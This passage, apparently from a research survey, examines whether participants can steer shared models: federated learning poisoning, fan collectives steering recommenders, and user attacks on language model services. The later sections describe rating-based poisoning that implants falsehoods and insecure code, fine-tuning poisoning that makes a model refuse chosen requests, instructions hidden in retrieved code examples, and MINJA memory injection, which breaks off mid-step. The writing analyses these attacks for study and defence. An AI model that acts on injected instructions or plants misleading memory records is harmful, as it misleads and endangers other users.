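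Sharing is still worthwhile here, because a client training alone would have an error of about 0.1, ten times the minimum. The minimum stays constant only if α, the *fraction* of Byzantine clients, stays constant. If there is only one Byzantine client and honest clients keep joining, both α and the damage shrink.

The trimmed mean comes close to this limit under Yin and colleagues' assumptions. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) makes weaker assumptions about the data, under which the worst-case error of the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean is larger than the best achievable by a factor of √d, where d is the number of weights. The gap therefore grows with model size, reaching a factor of 1,000 for a model with a million weights.

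### Honest outliers and careful liars

Hospital E could be an honest children's hospital whose patients really do need a different model. In that case the operator should want the full mean, (4, 0.2), but if E is Byzantine, the operator should want the mean of the other four, (2, 2.5). These answers are about 3.05 apart, so whatever the server outputs will be at least 1.52 away from one of them. A cleverer formula can't fix this, because the server receives the same five updates in both cases.

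Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, turn this argument into a general proof. They describe heterogeneity with two numbers, G and B, such that the average squared distance between the honest clients' gradients and their mean is never more than

G² + B² × (length of the mean gradient)².

G measures how much the clients still disagree at the best shared model, where the mean gradient is zero. B measures how quickly their disagreement can grow as the model moves away from that point. With f Byzantine clients out of n, no algorithm can guarantee a useful result unless

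f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

If B is 0, almost half the clients can be Byzantine. If B is 1, the limit is a third, and if B is 2, it is a sixth. Even below the limit, the guaranteed excess loss can't be smaller than a constant times

G² × f/(n − (2 + B²)f).

When 10 of 100 clients are Byzantine, raising B from 0 to 2 doubles this minimum. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) uses a similar argument. It constructs two problems that have different best models but give the same result under a robust rule, so any training method that relies on that result must be wrong on at least one of them.

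A strategic client can avoid looking like E. Hospital A's update has length 2.24, so A could multiply it by 2.2 and still stay below the clipping limit of 5. The operator could lower the limit, but a limit below 4.24 would also shrink D's honest update. A can also shift the median without standing out. If A reports 2.9 instead of 2 for the second weight, the median rises from 2 to 2.9, which is well within the range of the other hospitals' reports. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* assumes that attackers know the clipping limit and stay within it. A regular participant might find the limit by trial and error.

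Chakarov and colleagues repeated their three-client neural network experiments with the coordinate-wise median. Amplification had a smaller effect than under the mean, but it was still harmful.

In a simple case, the median would have stopped this strategy completely. The first three clients in their earlier example have best values of x at 0, 1 and 2. Under the mean, training settles at 1.4 if everyone is honest and at 1 if client 1 triples its gradient. Under the median, it settles at 1 either way, because training stops where the middle gradient is zero, and multiplying a gradient by a positive number never changes its sign. Neural networks train on noisy gradients for a limited number of steps, which may explain the remaining effect, although Chakarov and colleagues didn't test the cause.

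### How many bad clients are realistic?

Early research often assumed that attackers controlled 20 to 50 percent of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google, argued in 2021 that this was absurd for large services. Gboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million Android devices to control a quarter of them. They thought an attacker might realistically poison the data on 0.1 percent of clients but the model updates on only 0.01 percent, because altering updates requires breaking into the devices.

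They then tested their own improved attacks at these levels against a plain mean. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

Shejwalkar and colleagues called the plain mean "highly robust" on this evidence. That seems fair for data poisoning, but losing ten points of accuracy when one client in 10,000 attacks is a lot. In their tests of robust rules, accuracy usually fell by less than 1 percent even with 1 percent of clients attacking, and simple norm clipping worked as well as more elaborate rules.

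Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) responded with a stronger attack in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*. They noticed that earlier attacks partly cancelled themselves out from one round to the next, and their more consistent attack broke eight defences without any knowledge of honest clients' data. In 2025, Khan and colleagues, again including Shejwalkar, found problems with the evidence for the defences. Of 50 papers proposing defences, about 30 percent tested only on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which models are naturally hard to poison, and 40 percent used simplistic attacks.

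The disagreement continued with *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested targeted attacks with 1 to 10 percent malicious clients, a plain mean and random selection of clients. Random selection matters because a client with a one-in-ten chance of selection each round has only a 0.001 percent chance of taking part in five given rounds in a row. Under these conditions, many attacks became weak or unstable, or damaged the model so visibly that an operator would notice, but several still worked well on photographs and text. The paper also found that only three of 14 federated learning platforms listed a robust rule such as Krum among their security features, so the results for the plain mean matter in practice.

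Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, tried to answer the objection that coordinating thousands of hacked devices is too expensive. In their attack, each device works alone, and it still got past eight defences. The attacker no longer has to coordinate the devices, but still has to infect them. Mouri and colleagues cite earlier findings that successful attacks typically need about 20 percent of clients, or 200,000 devices in a pool of a million. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) describes an attack that defeats Krum and the trimmed mean, but calls its requirements "demanding". The attacker must control several clients and know which rule the server uses.

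Both sides could be right, since an attack can be very effective and still too expensive to carry out. But a customer who is already a client doesn't need to hack any devices. In a pool of ten hospitals, each hospital is 10 percent of the clients, which is 1,000 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning on phones. They think such attacks are unlikely in cross-silo training because the clients have signed contracts and professionals maintain their software. Good maintenance keeps intruders out, but it doesn't stop a hospital from manipulating the model. A contract might stop the hospital if the operator can prove what it did.

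### Federated language models

Organisations can also use federated learning to *fine-tune* a language model, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested this with Llama2-7B, a fairly small model from Meta. Each client had 500 examples of instructions and answers, and 10 percent of the clients tried to make the model refuse a chosen kind of request. The model refused about 59 percent of these requests when those clients only poisoned their data, and about 66 percent when they altered their updates. It refused fewer than 10 percent of other requests, so most users would have noticed little.

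Data poisoning was almost as effective as model poisoning here, so a participant wouldn't have needed to alter the training software. An attacker is unlikely to control ten percent of a billion phones, but a single company in a group of ten would have that share. The experiment shows what an attacker with that share can do, but not whether a robust rule would have prevented it. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) finds that existing defences are often unstable on the large updates that language models produce and poor at catching subtle malicious changes.

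Honest clients can cause similar damage by accident. *FedDetox* (2026) describes "unintended data poisoning", in which ordinary private text, such as emotional emails, weakens a model's safety training. A median or trimmed mean would offer little protection if most clients had such text, because their updates would not be outliers.

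## Can users steer a recommender system for everyone else?

In simulations, a few hundred organised users can make a recommender suggest a song far more often than its share of the data would justify, though still to only a small fraction of listeners. There is less evidence from real platforms. Some people say they try to influence other users' feeds, but their accounts don't show how often they succeed.

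### From fake accounts to real fans

The oldest method is the *shilling attack*, which uses fake accounts. Many recommenders rely on *collaborative filtering*, which predicts what one person will like from the behaviour of people with similar tastes. A seller could open 50 fake accounts, use each one to rate popular books much as real readers do, and then give his own book five stars. The system would then recommend his book to real readers whose tastes seem to match those of the fake accounts. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) point out in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* that attackers can design fake profiles almost however they like, and that such attacks often harm the company's service considerably. Operators can look for fake profiles or limit each account's influence.

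Real users are more constrained, because they still use the data they change. A fan who fills a playlist with 30 copies of one song ruins it. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner therefore allow each member of a group only one edit per playlist, such as adding a song.

### Why small groups can matter

Moritz Hardt and three colleagues introduced a general framework for such groups in 2023 under the name *algorithmic collective action*. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, restate it as follows. A fraction α of users forms a collective and edits its data by an agreed rule. The operator then trains on the mixture

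P = αP₁ + (1 − α)P₀,

where P₀ is the distribution of ordinary data and P₁ is the distribution of the collective's edited data. The collective's success, S(α), is the chance that the trained model gives the result the collective wants in a case drawn from the general population.

One test case is a model that reads résumés and predicts suitable jobs. Members of the collective insert an unusual character into their résumés every 20 words and label the résumés "software developer". If the plan works, the model will predict that job for any résumé with the character in it.

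For a model that fits its training data perfectly, Hardt and colleagues' guarantee simplifies to

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ × Δ.

Here ξ is the share of ordinary data that already contains the signal. Δ measures how strongly those data favour a different answer, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The formula compares the collective's examples of the signal with everyone else's. Suppose the collective has 1 percent of users and Δ is 1. If one ordinary résumé in 10,000 contains the signal, the collective is guaranteed at least 99 percent success. If one in 200 does, the guarantee falls to about 50 percent, and if one in 100 does, it falls to 1 percent. A small group can therefore dominate a part of the data that hardly anyone else uses, much as Timothy Connor could on his quiet street.

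Recommenders are harder to steer in one respect. Someone who knows the résumé trick can add the character to a new résumé, but fans can't edit strangers' playlists, so they have to link their song to situations that strangers will be in anyway.

### One song per playlist

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner tested this on *automatic playlist continuation*, in which a streaming service takes the opening songs of a playlist and recommends more. They used a public version of a model that the streaming service Deezer has deployed to all its users. They trained it on Spotify's Million Playlist Dataset, a collection of playlists that US users made between 2010 and 2017.

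Each playlist stood for one user. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner picked a random group of playlists as the collective, inserted the same new song into each, and trained the model on the resulting data. They then tested it on 10,000 other playlists, giving it the first one to ten songs of each.

The model represents every song, and every sequence of songs, as a list of numbers. It compares the sequence so far with each possible next song and recommends the K best matches. A song ranked K + 1 is not recommended, so strongly linking a song to a few sequences promotes it more than weakly linking it to many. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner tried two ways to create strong links.

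In the first, each member finds the rarest song in the playlist and puts the new song right after it. Almost half of the songs in the dataset occur only once, so the model has little other evidence about what should follow them. If a song appears in two playlists and the collective edits one, the new song follows it half the time.

In the second method, members count how often each song appears across all their playlists, then put the new song in each playlist just before the song with the highest count. The model then learns to suggest the new song in the situations that usually lead to those popular songs. This method has to compete with many ordinary playlists, so it starts to work only when the collective has about 0.1 percent of the data.

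To compare groups of different sizes, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner define *amplification* as

(S(α) − S(0))/α.

S(α) is now the share of test playlists for which the model recommends the song. S(0), the share without the collective, was zero because the song was new. An amplification of 1 means the song's share of test playlists equals its share of training playlists.

The paper's introduction reports an amplification of up to 25 from as few as 60 playlists, but its detailed results give this figure for a collective with 0.025 percent of the data, or about 250 playlists. Either way, the song would get little exposure. Multiplying the amplification by α shows that the model would recommend the song for about 15 of the 10,000 test playlists if the collective had 60 playlists, and for about 63 if it had 250. If each list of recommendations had 50 songs, 63 appearances would be about one in every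 8,000 recommendations.

The next table applies the same conversion to other group sizes. The first three rows use the rare-song method, and the last uses the popular-song method.

| Playlists in the collective | Share of data (α) | Amplification | Share of test playlists that get the song |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.02% | 22.8 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 16.4 | 1.6% |
| 2,000 | 0.2% | 10.7 | 2.1% |
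| 20,000 | 2% | about 10 | about 20% |

Small groups get the most exposure per member, but large groups get far more in total. Two percent of users could get a song recommended to a fifth of all listeners, but on a service with 100 million users, that would take two million people.

Ordinary songs have much lower amplification. At an amplification of 25, the new song got 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that was equally common in the training data, which implies an amplification of only about 0.6 for the average song. The model recommends rare songs less than their share and common songs more. Even so, a typical song in 2 percent of playlists has an amplification of 1.8, less than a fifth of what the collective achieved at that size.

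The effect depended mostly on where members put the song. With 200 playlists, inserting it at a random position had no effect. With 1,000, random placement gave an average amplification of 3.4, but the results varied widely between runs. Always using the same position, such as first or sixth, had almost no effect at any number of playlists tested.

The fans don't need to know how the model works, but the rare-song method requires them to know which songs are rare. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner estimated this from the play counts that Spotify displays in its web player. The counts were from 2024 and the playlists were at least seven years old, but a collective with 1 percent of the data still got more than 85 percent of the amplification it would have had with perfect information. A collective with 0.1 percent got about half.

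Better training made the model easier to steer. For a collective of 1,000 playlists, the rare-song method had an amplification of 0.02 after one pass through the training data and about 19 after eight. The method exploits the model's ability to learn which songs follow which, so an operator can't easily remove the weakness without making recommendations worse.

A real campaign might go differently. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner chose their collective at random, whereas an artist's fans probably have similar tastes and playlists, which could limit the kinds of listener they reach. The simulation also ends after one round of training. A live service might then recommend the song less if listeners skipped it, or more if they saved it.

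### What other songs lose

A list of recommendations has a fixed number of places, so each place the new song gains is one that another song loses. If the new song is recommended for 20 percent of the test playlists, other songs lose 2,000 places. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner found that when the collective had 1 percent of the data, these losses were spread across songs of all levels of popularity, and no other song was affected nearly as much as the new one. Most artists would not notice the change, because the dataset has more than two million songs.

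Listeners' recommendations also got only slightly worse. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner counted a recommendation as relevant if the song appeared in the hidden part of the test playlist. Even with large collectives, the new song replaced a relevant one less than 15 percent of the time, and the model's overall accuracy hardly changed. Members of the collective also got recommendations as good as before.

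The experiment shows that the campaign did little harm to listeners, but it can't show whether they would have enjoyed the new song, because nobody outside the collective had it in a playlist.

### Mistakes and rival groups

Real groups make mistakes, so Karan and colleagues repeated the résumé experiment with some members using the wrong character, putting it in the wrong places or choosing the wrong job label. A perfectly coordinated collective with 0.5 percent of the data succeeded almost every time. When a large share of its members got both the character and the label wrong, its success rate fell below 60 percent. Getting only the character wrong lowered the rate much less.

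A smaller, more careful group could even beat a larger one. A collective with 0.25 percent of the data and 10 percent of its members making mistakes did better than one with 0.5 percent of the data and 40 percent making mistakes. There were 20,000 training résumés, so the smaller group had about 45 correct résumés and the larger about 60. The larger group still did worse, which suggests that its 40 or so incorrect résumés interfered with what the model learned from the correct ones.

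Rival groups can have the same effect. Karan and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which two collectives used the same character as a signal for different job labels, and both became much less successful. In some cases the collectives interfered with each other even when they used different characters, perhaps because the model treated the characters as similar.

Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, extend Hardt and colleagues' guarantee to any number of groups. For a model that fits its data perfectly, rivals reduce a group's guaranteed success by

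overlap × (total size of groups with other goals)/(the group's own size),

where the overlap is how often other groups' edited data contain this group's signal. If two equally large groups want different results and their signals overlap 20 percent of the time, each loses 20 percentage points of guaranteed success. If one is three times as large as the other, the smaller loses 60 points. Groups that want the same result cause each other no such loss. These are worst-case guarantees, and a group may do better in practice.

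A fan club rarely knows what other groups are planning. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) gives guarantees that a group can calculate from its own data, either by assuming the worst about its rivals or by using whatever it knows about them. The main version assumes that members' data looked like everyone else's before they edited it. That is doubtful for fans of one artist, but another version corrects for groups that differ from the population.

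These results on mistakes and rivals all concern classifiers, which choose one label per case. A recommender may have more room for rivals, because a list has many places and fan clubs could link their songs to different rare songs. Mistakes would still hurt a small club, since 200 playlists with the song in random positions had no effect.

### How many people try?

A collective can succeed only if people are willing to change their behaviour for the algorithm. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, using a music player they had built. They recruited 750 people and kept 657 after removing those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. They told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about what people in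 general like.

Participants listened to music in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, some were told that the algorithm would give more weight to their likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song. A third group was told neither. The player picked songs at random for everyone, so the groups differed only in what they believed about the algorithm.

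Participants who heard about likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who heard about listening time. Those who expected personal recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, and skipped three more within the first five seconds. Participants may have been trying to please the researchers, but that can't easily explain why the listening-time group, whose instructions never mentioned ratings, rated fewer songs than the group with no information.

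This is good evidence that people adapt to what they believe about an algorithm. It doesn't show that they give false ratings, because someone who expects a reward for rating songs may rate more of them honestly. In the survey afterwards, though, some participants did describe giving false ratings. One gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, to hear more punk. About 47 percent of participants described adapting their behaviour on real platforms, but this figure is uncertain because ChatGPT sorted the written answers in ten separate sessions, and its results had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

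Users who tune their own feeds can still mislead the platform. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) shows in a theoretical model that this tuning may help the platform at first, because users give it hints it would otherwise miss. But the data can mislead the platform when it changes its algorithm. Suppose a woman enjoys cat videos but avoids clicking on them because one click fills her feed with them. If the platform fixes this overreaction, its old data will still suggest that she dislikes cat videos.

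Boutilier and colleagues at Google Research expected strategic behaviour by users to be "relatively limited", if it existed at all. They thought that creators and sellers had more reason to be strategic, and that users would rarely think through how the whole system works. They had no data for this prediction. It conflicts with the music experiment less than it seems to, because they don't count liking a song to get more like it as strategic if the user trusts the recommender to act in their interests. They also expected that users who did act strategically would often be promoting their favourite creators, as organised fans do.

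The more relevant question is how many people try to change *other people's* recommendations. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of social media, streaming or music platforms, recruited online.

| Have you ever intentionally… | Yes, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| interacted with something to affect your own recommendations? | 68 |
| avoided something to affect your own recommendations? | 62 |
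| interacted with something to affect other people's recommendations? | 20 |
| avoided something to affect other people's recommendations? | 20 |

Thirty-two people answered yes to at least one of the last two questions. Most of those who had interacted with something wanted to promote creators they liked or morally supported. Those who had avoided something often wanted to stop harmful content, such as a sensational news post, from spreading.

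That is more than Boutilier and colleagues' prediction would suggest, but the survey was small and asked whether people had *ever* done this. Some answers also had little to do with steering the system. For example, two people avoided content because they didn't want others to know they had seen it. Most of the people who had done this were probably acting alone, which would have almost no effect on a large platform. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner saw no sign in Spotify's playlists from 2010 to 2017 that groups were already using methods like theirs.

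Organised campaigns do exist. Fedorova and colleagues describe TikTok users who deliberately interact with books by marginalised authors because they believe the algorithm suppresses them. Karan and colleagues cite a 2021 article in the *Independent* about Taylor Swift fans sharing tips for making the old version of her album *Fearless* disappear when she released a new one.

### Is it fair?

Supporters of such campaigns can argue that recommenders already treat artists unequally. When Baumann and Mendler-Dünner ran Deezer's model without a collective, 10 percent of artists got 80 percent of the recommendations. Obscure songs got even less exposure than their small share of playlists would justify, so supporters could see organised fans as correcting a bias.

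Fedorova and colleagues argue theoretically that, under the right conditions, mainstream users can improve recommendations for some users with minority tastes without making anyone's worse. Their recommender sees only some of users' ratings and simplifies them into a few broad patterns of taste. This simplification may lose a minority's unusual tastes, so its members get popular items they don't want. If enough mainstream users give a high rating to one of the minority's favourites, the minority's pattern becomes strong enough for the system to keep. If they go too far, the system will misclassify them as members of the minority. The platform may also gain, either from more accurate recommendations or from the extra activity.

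They also tried this in a simulation with data from Goodreads, a website where readers list and review books. Members of the collective added one of ten little-known books to their shelves, along with an older book by at least one of the ten authors. The model chose two of four books for each test reader. Before the campaign, it picked Allan Stratton's book for two of the 21 test readers who had really shelved it. Afterwards, it picked the book for all 21, and its overall accuracy fell by at most 0.2 percent.

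This fills a gap in the playlist study by showing that a campaign can help people who really want the neglected item. But the collective was very large, made up of 80 percent of the readers who had shelved one of the 30 most popular books. Fedorova and colleagues expect smaller groups to work as well, but they didn't test any.

The case against these methods is that they work just as well for artists who aren't neglected. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that stars could use them to get even more exposure, and that one person with many playlists could use them for private gain. Their results suggest that a newcomer whose fans control 200 playlists would reach about 0.5 percent of listeners, while a star whose fans control 20,000 would reach about 20 percent. An artist with no organised fans would only lose places to both.

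A fan who adds a song they love to a playlist is reporting their taste honestly, even if they choose its position strategically. The mainstream users in Fedorova and colleagues' model misreport theirs by giving high ratings to something that doesn't interest them, although they do it for a generous reason. The important question for listeners outside the group is whether they want what the campaign gets recommended to them. An operator could get some idea of this from whether those listeners finish the song or skip it.

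## Can an ordinary user change a language model service for all its users?

In experiments, ordinary users have changed what a language model tells other people by rating its answers or by leaving records in a memory that an AI agent shares between users. Ratings had large effects when the model had to choose between two given answers, but usually small ones when it answered in its own words. Shared memory was easier to exploit, although a few honest records sometimes stopped the attack. The researchers used systems they had set up themselves, so their results don't show how well either method would work on a commercial service.

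### How a rating can teach a model something false

A chatbot user can't write the answers that the model trains on and can only rate the model's own answers as good or bad. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for users to encourage the model to say things it doesn't already say.

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same request in different ways. A user can write a request that makes the model sometimes give a true statement and sometimes a false one that the user has chosen. The user then gives a thumbs-up to the false answers and a thumbs-down to the true ones. If the operator trains the model on these ratings, the model learns to favor the false statement and may then repeat it to people who ask an ordinary question on the same subject.

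The method works only if the answers vary. Suppose the model gives the false answer with probability p. The user can reward that answer only when it appears, so his chance of doing so is p. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, each reward then pushes the model by an amount proportional to 1 − p, because an answer that is already almost certain can hardly become more likely. The average push per request is therefore proportional to

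p(1 − p),

which is largest when p is one half. If p is 0.01 or 0.99, the push is only about 4 percent of that maximum. Hillel and colleagues used more complicated training methods, but they designed their requests for the same reason, aiming for roughly equal chances of a true and a false answer.

In response to such requests, GPT-5 gave the false statement 43 percent of the time. Two much smaller models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B-beta, gave it 47 and 68 percent of the time. Hillel and colleagues couldn't retrain GPT-5, so they tested only this first step on it.

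User ratings can affect commercial models, as OpenAI inadvertently showed with its sycophantic GPT-4o update. Hillel and colleagues studied what a single user could do deliberately.

### What the ratings changed

Their main experiments used Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The standard training set had 2,000 rated answers, with ten percent from a simulated attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary feedback. They trained the model with KTO, which makes answers marked "good" more likely and answers marked "bad" less likely, while keeping the model fairly close to its original version.

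They then tested the model in two ways, without the attacker's special request. In the forced-choice test, the model had to choose between the true and false statements. In the open test, it answered a plain question in its own words, and GPT-4o judged whether the answer contained the attacker's content.

| What the attacker promoted | Forced-choice test | Open test |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about invented animals | 51% or 65% false, up from 5% | No clear effect |
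| False financial news | 81% false, up from 34% | No clear effect |
| Insecure code | 53% insecure | 60% insecure |

Hillel and colleagues tried two kinds of request with the invented animals. The model favored the false claims 51 percent of the time when the attacker's request only asked for one of the two statements, and 65 percent when it also included the ordinary question that other users would ask. Random choice would give 50 percent, so the first attack left the model near chance on a claim it had almost always rejected. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so an operator who looked only at such tests wouldn't notice anything wrong.

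The code result is the most worrying because it appeared in open-ended answers. The attacker rewarded programs that skipped a standard security check when connecting to a website. After training, 60 percent of the model's programs for such tasks left out the check, which could let a criminal intercept a user's data. The model could already write code this way, so the ratings only had to make it do so more often. Hillel and colleagues suggest that replacing something a model has learned with a false fact is harder.

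The open tests on invented animals and false news support that explanation. Hillel and colleagues tried training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, with 10 to 40 percent from the attacker, and the model went back to its usual answers. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, only 16 percent of the model's open answers contained the attacker's content. No single customer could supply half of a large service's feedback. Hillel and colleagues expect a large enough number of poisoned ratings to close the gap, but 16 percent from 5,000 poisoned ratings is weak evidence for that.

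The training method itself can teach false facts. When Hillel and colleagues wrote the poisoned answers directly into the training data, the model chose the falsehood in 97 percent of forced-choice tests and stated it in 93 percent of open answers. Ordinary users can't write to the training data. They can only rate the answers the model gives to their own strange requests, and much of the effect disappears when someone else asks a normal question.

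The results were also weaker with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the model to prefer the better-rated of two answers. The model chose the false claim in 11 percent of forced-choice tests and made it in 5 percent of open answers. Hillel and colleagues call these effects "comparable" to those under KTO, but 11 percent is far below 51 or 65 percent. The vulnerability may exist under both methods but matter much more under KTO.

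### Preferring an answer without giving it

A model can pick a false answer over a true one in a forced choice, yet almost never give it in an open reply. Suppose that before training, a model gives the true answer 20 percent of the time and the false one 0.1 percent of the time, with many other answers making up the rest. After training, it gives the true answer 0.05 percent of the time and the false one 0.2 percent. The model now favours the false answer by four to one when it must choose between the two, but gives it in only one of every 500 open replies.

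*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar gap for a stronger attacker, who could write the training answers. The attacker wanted the models to express a negative view of AI whenever the subject came up. After DPO training in which 10 percent of the pairs were poisoned, two models ranked the attacker's answer higher in about 99 percent of comparisons. But in open replies to new questions, one model produced the attacker's content 30 percent of the time and the other 7 percent. This may be because DPO rewards a model for ranking one answer above another, without directly making the higher-ranked answer likely.

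Forced-choice results can therefore make an attack look much more effective than it would be for people using a chatbot. They matter more for systems that use a model to choose between fixed options, such as two products or two job candidates.

### Does the number of bad ratings matter, or their share?

A small number of dishonest ratings can influence a model even when honest ratings far outnumber them. Hillel and colleagues varied the amounts of poisoned and clean feedback in the false-news experiment and found that the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false news in 73 percent of forced-choice tests, compared with 34 percent without poisoning.

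Hillel and colleagues think this is because the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while most clean examples are about something else and don't counteract them. For example, a thumbs-up on a cake recipe doesn't correct a false claim about the stock market. They also cite Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that the number of examples needed to poison a language model stays nearly constant however large the training set is.

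The effect of poisoned ratings probably depends on how many honest ratings concern the same subject. Suppose one clean rating in 2,000 is about the stock market. A set of 10,000 clean ratings has five of these, so 100 poisoned ones outnumber them by 20 to one. A set of a million has 500, which outnumber the poisoned ones by five to one. An invented animal that nobody else asks about would have no honest ratings in either set. Small groups have the same advantage when they use a rare signal in a résumé or follow a rare song in a playlist.

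Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, provide some theory for this. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the general name for training on people's preferences.) Their attacker flips labels in an existing dataset, so that the worse answer in a pair counts as the better one. They study a simplified model that scores each answer by a weighted sum of its features, and train it with DPO. Flipping the label of pair i then always changes the training gradient by the same amount, whatever the model's current weights:

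change = oᵢ × β × (features of the first answer − features of the second).

Here oᵢ is +1 if the first answer originally won and −1 if it lost, and β is a setting that controls how strongly DPO reacts to each comparison. The attacker has a particular model in mind. At that model, the honest data still produce a gradient g, which would pull training away from it. The attacker has to find flips whose changes add up to −g and cancel this pull. No flip can produce a change longer than 2β, so the attack needs at least

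(length of g)/(2β)

flips. If g has length 10 and β is 0.1, the minimum is 50. In this formula, honest comparisons that contradict the attacker make g longer, while comparisons on entirely unrelated features don't affect it. That fits Hillel and colleagues' explanation of why clean feedback on other subjects gave so little protection.

However, an ordinary user is much weaker than this attacker, who can see the whole dataset and reverse other people's labels. A user can only add new ratings. Yang and colleagues cite a proof by Nika and colleagues (2025) that the number of poisoned pairs an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) also notes that adding data may require a large poisoned set, whereas a small number of well-chosen flips can be enough.

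The proof seems to contradict the false-news experiment, in which the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. Both could be right if they describe attackers with different goals. An attacker who wants to change a model's behaviour in general has to outweigh all the honest data, but one who wants to change its answer about one obscure subject only has to outweigh the honest data on that subject.

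### What nobody has tested on a commercial service

One person could give 100 ratings in an afternoon, but they matter only if the operator trains on them. If the operator uses one rating in a thousand, the user would need to give 100,000, on average, to get 100 into the training set. Companies rarely publish what share of ratings they use. They may also discard repetitive ratings, limit how many they take from each account or, as OpenAI did, combine ratings with other signals. Hillel and colleagues, who contacted the major providers about the problem, say that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate.

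It is also unclear whether larger models are easier or harder to manipulate. They store more facts, which might make false claims harder to implant, but they also follow instructions more reliably and learn more from each example. Hillel and colleagues' retraining experiments don't settle this, since both models they trained had about 7 billion weights.

An operator can avoid the problem in some subjects by not training on ratings. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that when a fixed rule scores the model's answers, for example by checking a calculation, there are no outside preference labels for an attacker to corrupt. This protection assumes that the operator runs the training on computers it trusts. It also requires a rule for identifying good answers, which is much easier to write for arithmetic than for advice on a difficult conversation with a friend.

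### When users can write the training answer

Many coding assistants record both users' ratings and how programmers change the suggested code. An operator may treat the corrected version as an example of what the assistant should have written. A user who makes a bad "correction" then writes the training answer himself, which puts him in a similar position to the attacker who achieved 93 percent in Hillel and colleagues' open tests.

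Sun, Du and colleagues (2024), in *FDI*, examined how coding assistants use this feedback. They found published examples of seven components that learn from it or reuse it, including the language model, the filter that blocks insecure suggestions, the part that ranks several suggestions before showing one, and a cache that gives a stored answer when someone repeats an earlier question. An attacker might therefore change what other programmers see without changing the language model.

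Sun and colleagues then built and attacked two systems:

- **Retrieved examples.** The first system was a reconstruction of Jigsaw, a research tool, with GPT-3.5 as its model. It saved users' corrected code and showed similar examples to the model when someone asked for help. Sun and colleagues hid instructions in the saved examples, which led the model to suggest dangerous commands, malicious web links and spam to other users.
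- **Continual training.** The second was an open-source code completion tool that they extended so that it kept training on users' feedback. A small number of poisoned samples taught it to suggest vulnerable code, advertisements and malicious software libraries in situations that the attacker had chosen.

Operators filter such feedback. Some systems discard code with syntax errors, and Jigsaw ignores corrections that change too much of the original suggestion. But an attacker can learn these rules by submitting several groups of harmless samples, with each group breaking a different possible rule, and seeing which groups affect the system after its next update. Sun and colleagues also tested existing defences and found them ineffective.

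Sun and colleagues' attacker uses automated accounts, but each account does only what a normal customer could do. The attack is commercially relevant because GitHub and Cursor both train on this kind of feedback. But neither of the targets was a live commercial product, and a company with millions of programmers as users may have much better filters and far more honest data.

### How one user's record reaches another

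The first of these two systems didn't need retraining because it looked up earlier users' examples. AI agents with long-term memory work similarly. After completing a task, the agent saves a record of the request and the steps it took. When a new request arrives, the agent searches its memory for records of the most similar earlier requests and places them before the new request. The language model reads both and tends to copy the approach in the earlier records.

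Sharing an agent's memory across a hospital can be very useful. If a nurse has asked how long a patient stayed in intensive care, the agent can reuse the same database search when a doctor asks about another patient. But a false record that one person leaves in the shared memory can also mislead everyone else. The effect can begin with the next question, without any change to the language model's weights.

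Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, showed how an ordinary user could plant such a record. Their attack, called MINJA, assumes that the attacker can't open the memory or see other people's requests. In their medical example, the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data. He proceeds in three steps:

1. He asks the agent normal questions about patient A, adding a plausible but false explanation of why it should look under patient B. The agent follows the explanation and saves the exchange.
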